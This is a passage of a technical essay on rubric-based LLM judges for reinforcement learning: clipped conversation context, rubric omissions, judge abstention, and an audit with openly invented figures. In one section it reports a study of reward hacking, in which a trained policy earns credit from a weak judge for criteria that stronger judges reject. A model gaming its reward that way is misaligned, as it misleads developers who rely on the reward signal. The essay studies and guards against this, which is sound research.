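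Suppose the conversation has 100,000 tokens and the policy writes 64 replies. If the rubric and a reply together take 1,500 tokens, the models read 196,000 tokens in total. If the judge read the whole conversation with every reply, the total would be about 6.4 million.

Small judges can work well in this role. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which raised the policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score only to 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as long.

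Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which part of a rubric matters most. Six inexpensive judges graded answers to 12 open-ended examination questions. Reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With neither, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose. Conversations rarely have an official answer, so a rubric has to include the fact that the grade depends on. A judge can't apply a criterion such as "Suits the user's situation" if it hasn't been given the situation. Lin had no human grades for comparison, and 12 questions are a small sample.

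### How errors in a rubric carry over

An omission from the rubric affects every reply the judge scores with it. Suppose the mirror rubric has three criteria, and a reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all three.

| Criterion | Weight | Drilling | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the mirror to the wall | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives clear steps | 3 | Yes | Yes |
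| Makes no holes, because of the lease | 10 | No | Yes |

The drilling reply scores 8/18 (0.44), and the leaning reply scores 13/18 (0.72). If the rubric's writer overlooks the lease, the drilling reply scores 1.00 and the leaning reply scores 0.38. Sampling more replies would then only give the policy more rewards for drilling.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested a judge based on Qwen3-8B on 300 difficult comparisons. It was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a good one and 49.3 percent with a bad one. The gain from good rubrics is probably overstated, because GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better reply from the worse one. They then trained a judge to reject rubrics that seemed misleading, which raised accuracy on a wider test from 81.3 to 87.8 percent. That judge had the full prompt, whereas a judge with only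 the rubric and the replies couldn't tell that the lease was missing.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the judge the source passage as well as the rubric, so the judge can check a reply's claims directly. For a long conversation, a developer could include the messages that each criterion is based on.

Even a correct rubric can be misapplied or too narrow. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked newly credited criteria with three stronger judges. When GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards for medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. When a stronger judge supplied the rewards, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Even then, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's replies were more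 complete but less accurate and less concise.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, since listing some qualities leads judges to neglect the rest. Adding judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no benefit from panels of different judges, possibly because the judges made the same mistakes.

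### Recognising that something is missing

A judge could also decline to give a verdict when its context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues, in *Sufficient Context* (2024), have a model decide whether a set of documents contains enough information to answer a question. They then sort answers into correct ones, wrong ones and abstentions. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), they found that models often answer when they should abstain. (One prompt in their appendix has the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient" the wrong way round, so anyone copying it should correct them.)

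The same overview cites a study by Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but poorly when it was misleading. The tenant's clipped conversation is closer to the second case, because the request looks complete. Models also tend to fill in missing facts themselves. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research by Yang and colleagues in which models answered by assuming omitted facts, without saying so, 41.1 percent of the time.

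Noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills, and *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) measures them separately. The clipping software can help a judge notice gaps, because it can record when it removes text. It could insert a note such as "42 earlier messages removed" with very little extra work. A judge trained on conversations with such notes might learn when to be cautious.

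If the judge abstains, the software can supply more text. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that look up missing evidence before they decide. In the mirror example, a judge could search the removed messages for whether the user is allowed to drill, and it would find the lease. Suppose a clipped conversation has 8,000 tokens and the full one has 100,000. If the judge requests the full text 15 percent of the time, it reads an average of 8,000 + 0.15 × 100,000 = 23,000 tokens per pair. Skipping those pairs would use fewer tokens, but it would remove the conversations in which early messages matter, as a length filter does.

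Developers should test abstention both on conversations with missing context and on conversations with enough context, because a judge that always abstains would pass every test where context is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) therefore measures whether answers are correct as well as how often models abstain when they should.

### An audit for missing context

A team that keeps its full conversations can measure how much clipping affects its own reward model:

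1. Draw a sample of pairs with enough long conversations, and score each pair with the full context and with the clipped context that the pipeline would supply. Keep the replies the same.
2. Score the pairs again with the full context and a harmless change, such as a reworded instruction to the judge. This shows how many verdicts change for unrelated reasons.
3. Have people read the full conversations and choose the better reply without knowing the model's verdicts. They should also mark the message that decided their choice.
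4. For pairs with a deciding message, swap the context for a version in which that fact is reversed, so that the other reply becomes better. The tenant's landlord might now allow drilling.
5. Count the changes in each direction and report them by the position of the deciding fact.

Labelling takes the most time. At 25 minutes per conversation, one person would need about 417 hours to label 1,000 pairs. If the team needs only the change in accuracy, it can label just the pairs whose verdicts changed, because the others add equally to both totals of correct verdicts. To estimate the accuracy level and the breakdown by position, the team also needs to label a random sample of the unchanged pairs.

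### The audit on 1,000 invented pairs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people label all 1,000 pairs, and the reward model is right on 800 with the full context and 770 with the clipped context.

| | Right when clipped | Wrong when clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Right with full context | 730 | 70 |
| Wrong with full context | 40 | 160 |

Accuracy drops by 3 points, but 110 of the 1,000 verdicts change, 70 from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. Labelling only those 110 pairs would take about 46 hours and give the same 3-point drop, (70 − 40) / 1,000. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is about 1 to 5 points.

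Some of the 110 changes may not have been caused by the missing text. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions changed 24 of 299 verdicts, or 8 percent. If the team's own control changed 50 verdicts, 25 in each direction, clipping would account for roughly 60 of the 110.

The breakdown by position shows where the damage is.

| Position of the deciding fact | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, clipped |
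|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message or the replies | 820 | 18 | 28 | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Earlier message that clipping keeps | 100 | 6 | 7 | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Message that clipping removes | 80 | 46 | 5 | 62.5% | 11.3% |

Clipping helps slightly in the first two groups, perhaps because it removes distracting text. In the third, it reduces the reward model's correct verdicts from 50 to 9 out of 80. With so few pairs, the 62.5 percent accuracy without clipping is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so a team that cares most about such cases should include more of them and adjust the overall average to account for the extra pairs.

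The reward model was wrong on 30 of the 80 pairs in the third group even with the full context, so a longer input limit wouldn't fix them. Those errors need changes in training, such as AttnRM or the extra pairs used for RRM, though neither has solved this problem. A better summary, a list of user facts or a rubric might fix the 46 pairs that the model got wrong only after clipping.

The swapped contexts test whether the 50 correct verdicts depended on the deciding fact. If 44 of them reverse when the fact does, the other 6 were probably right for another reason, such as the style of the reply.

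After choosing a repair, the team can run the same pairs again with the repaired context in place of the clipped one. A summary that recovers 35 of the 46 lost verdicts but makes 40 correct ones wrong among the other 920 pairs would lower overall accuracy. It might still be worth using if the recovered cases involve serious harm, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone on blood thinners.
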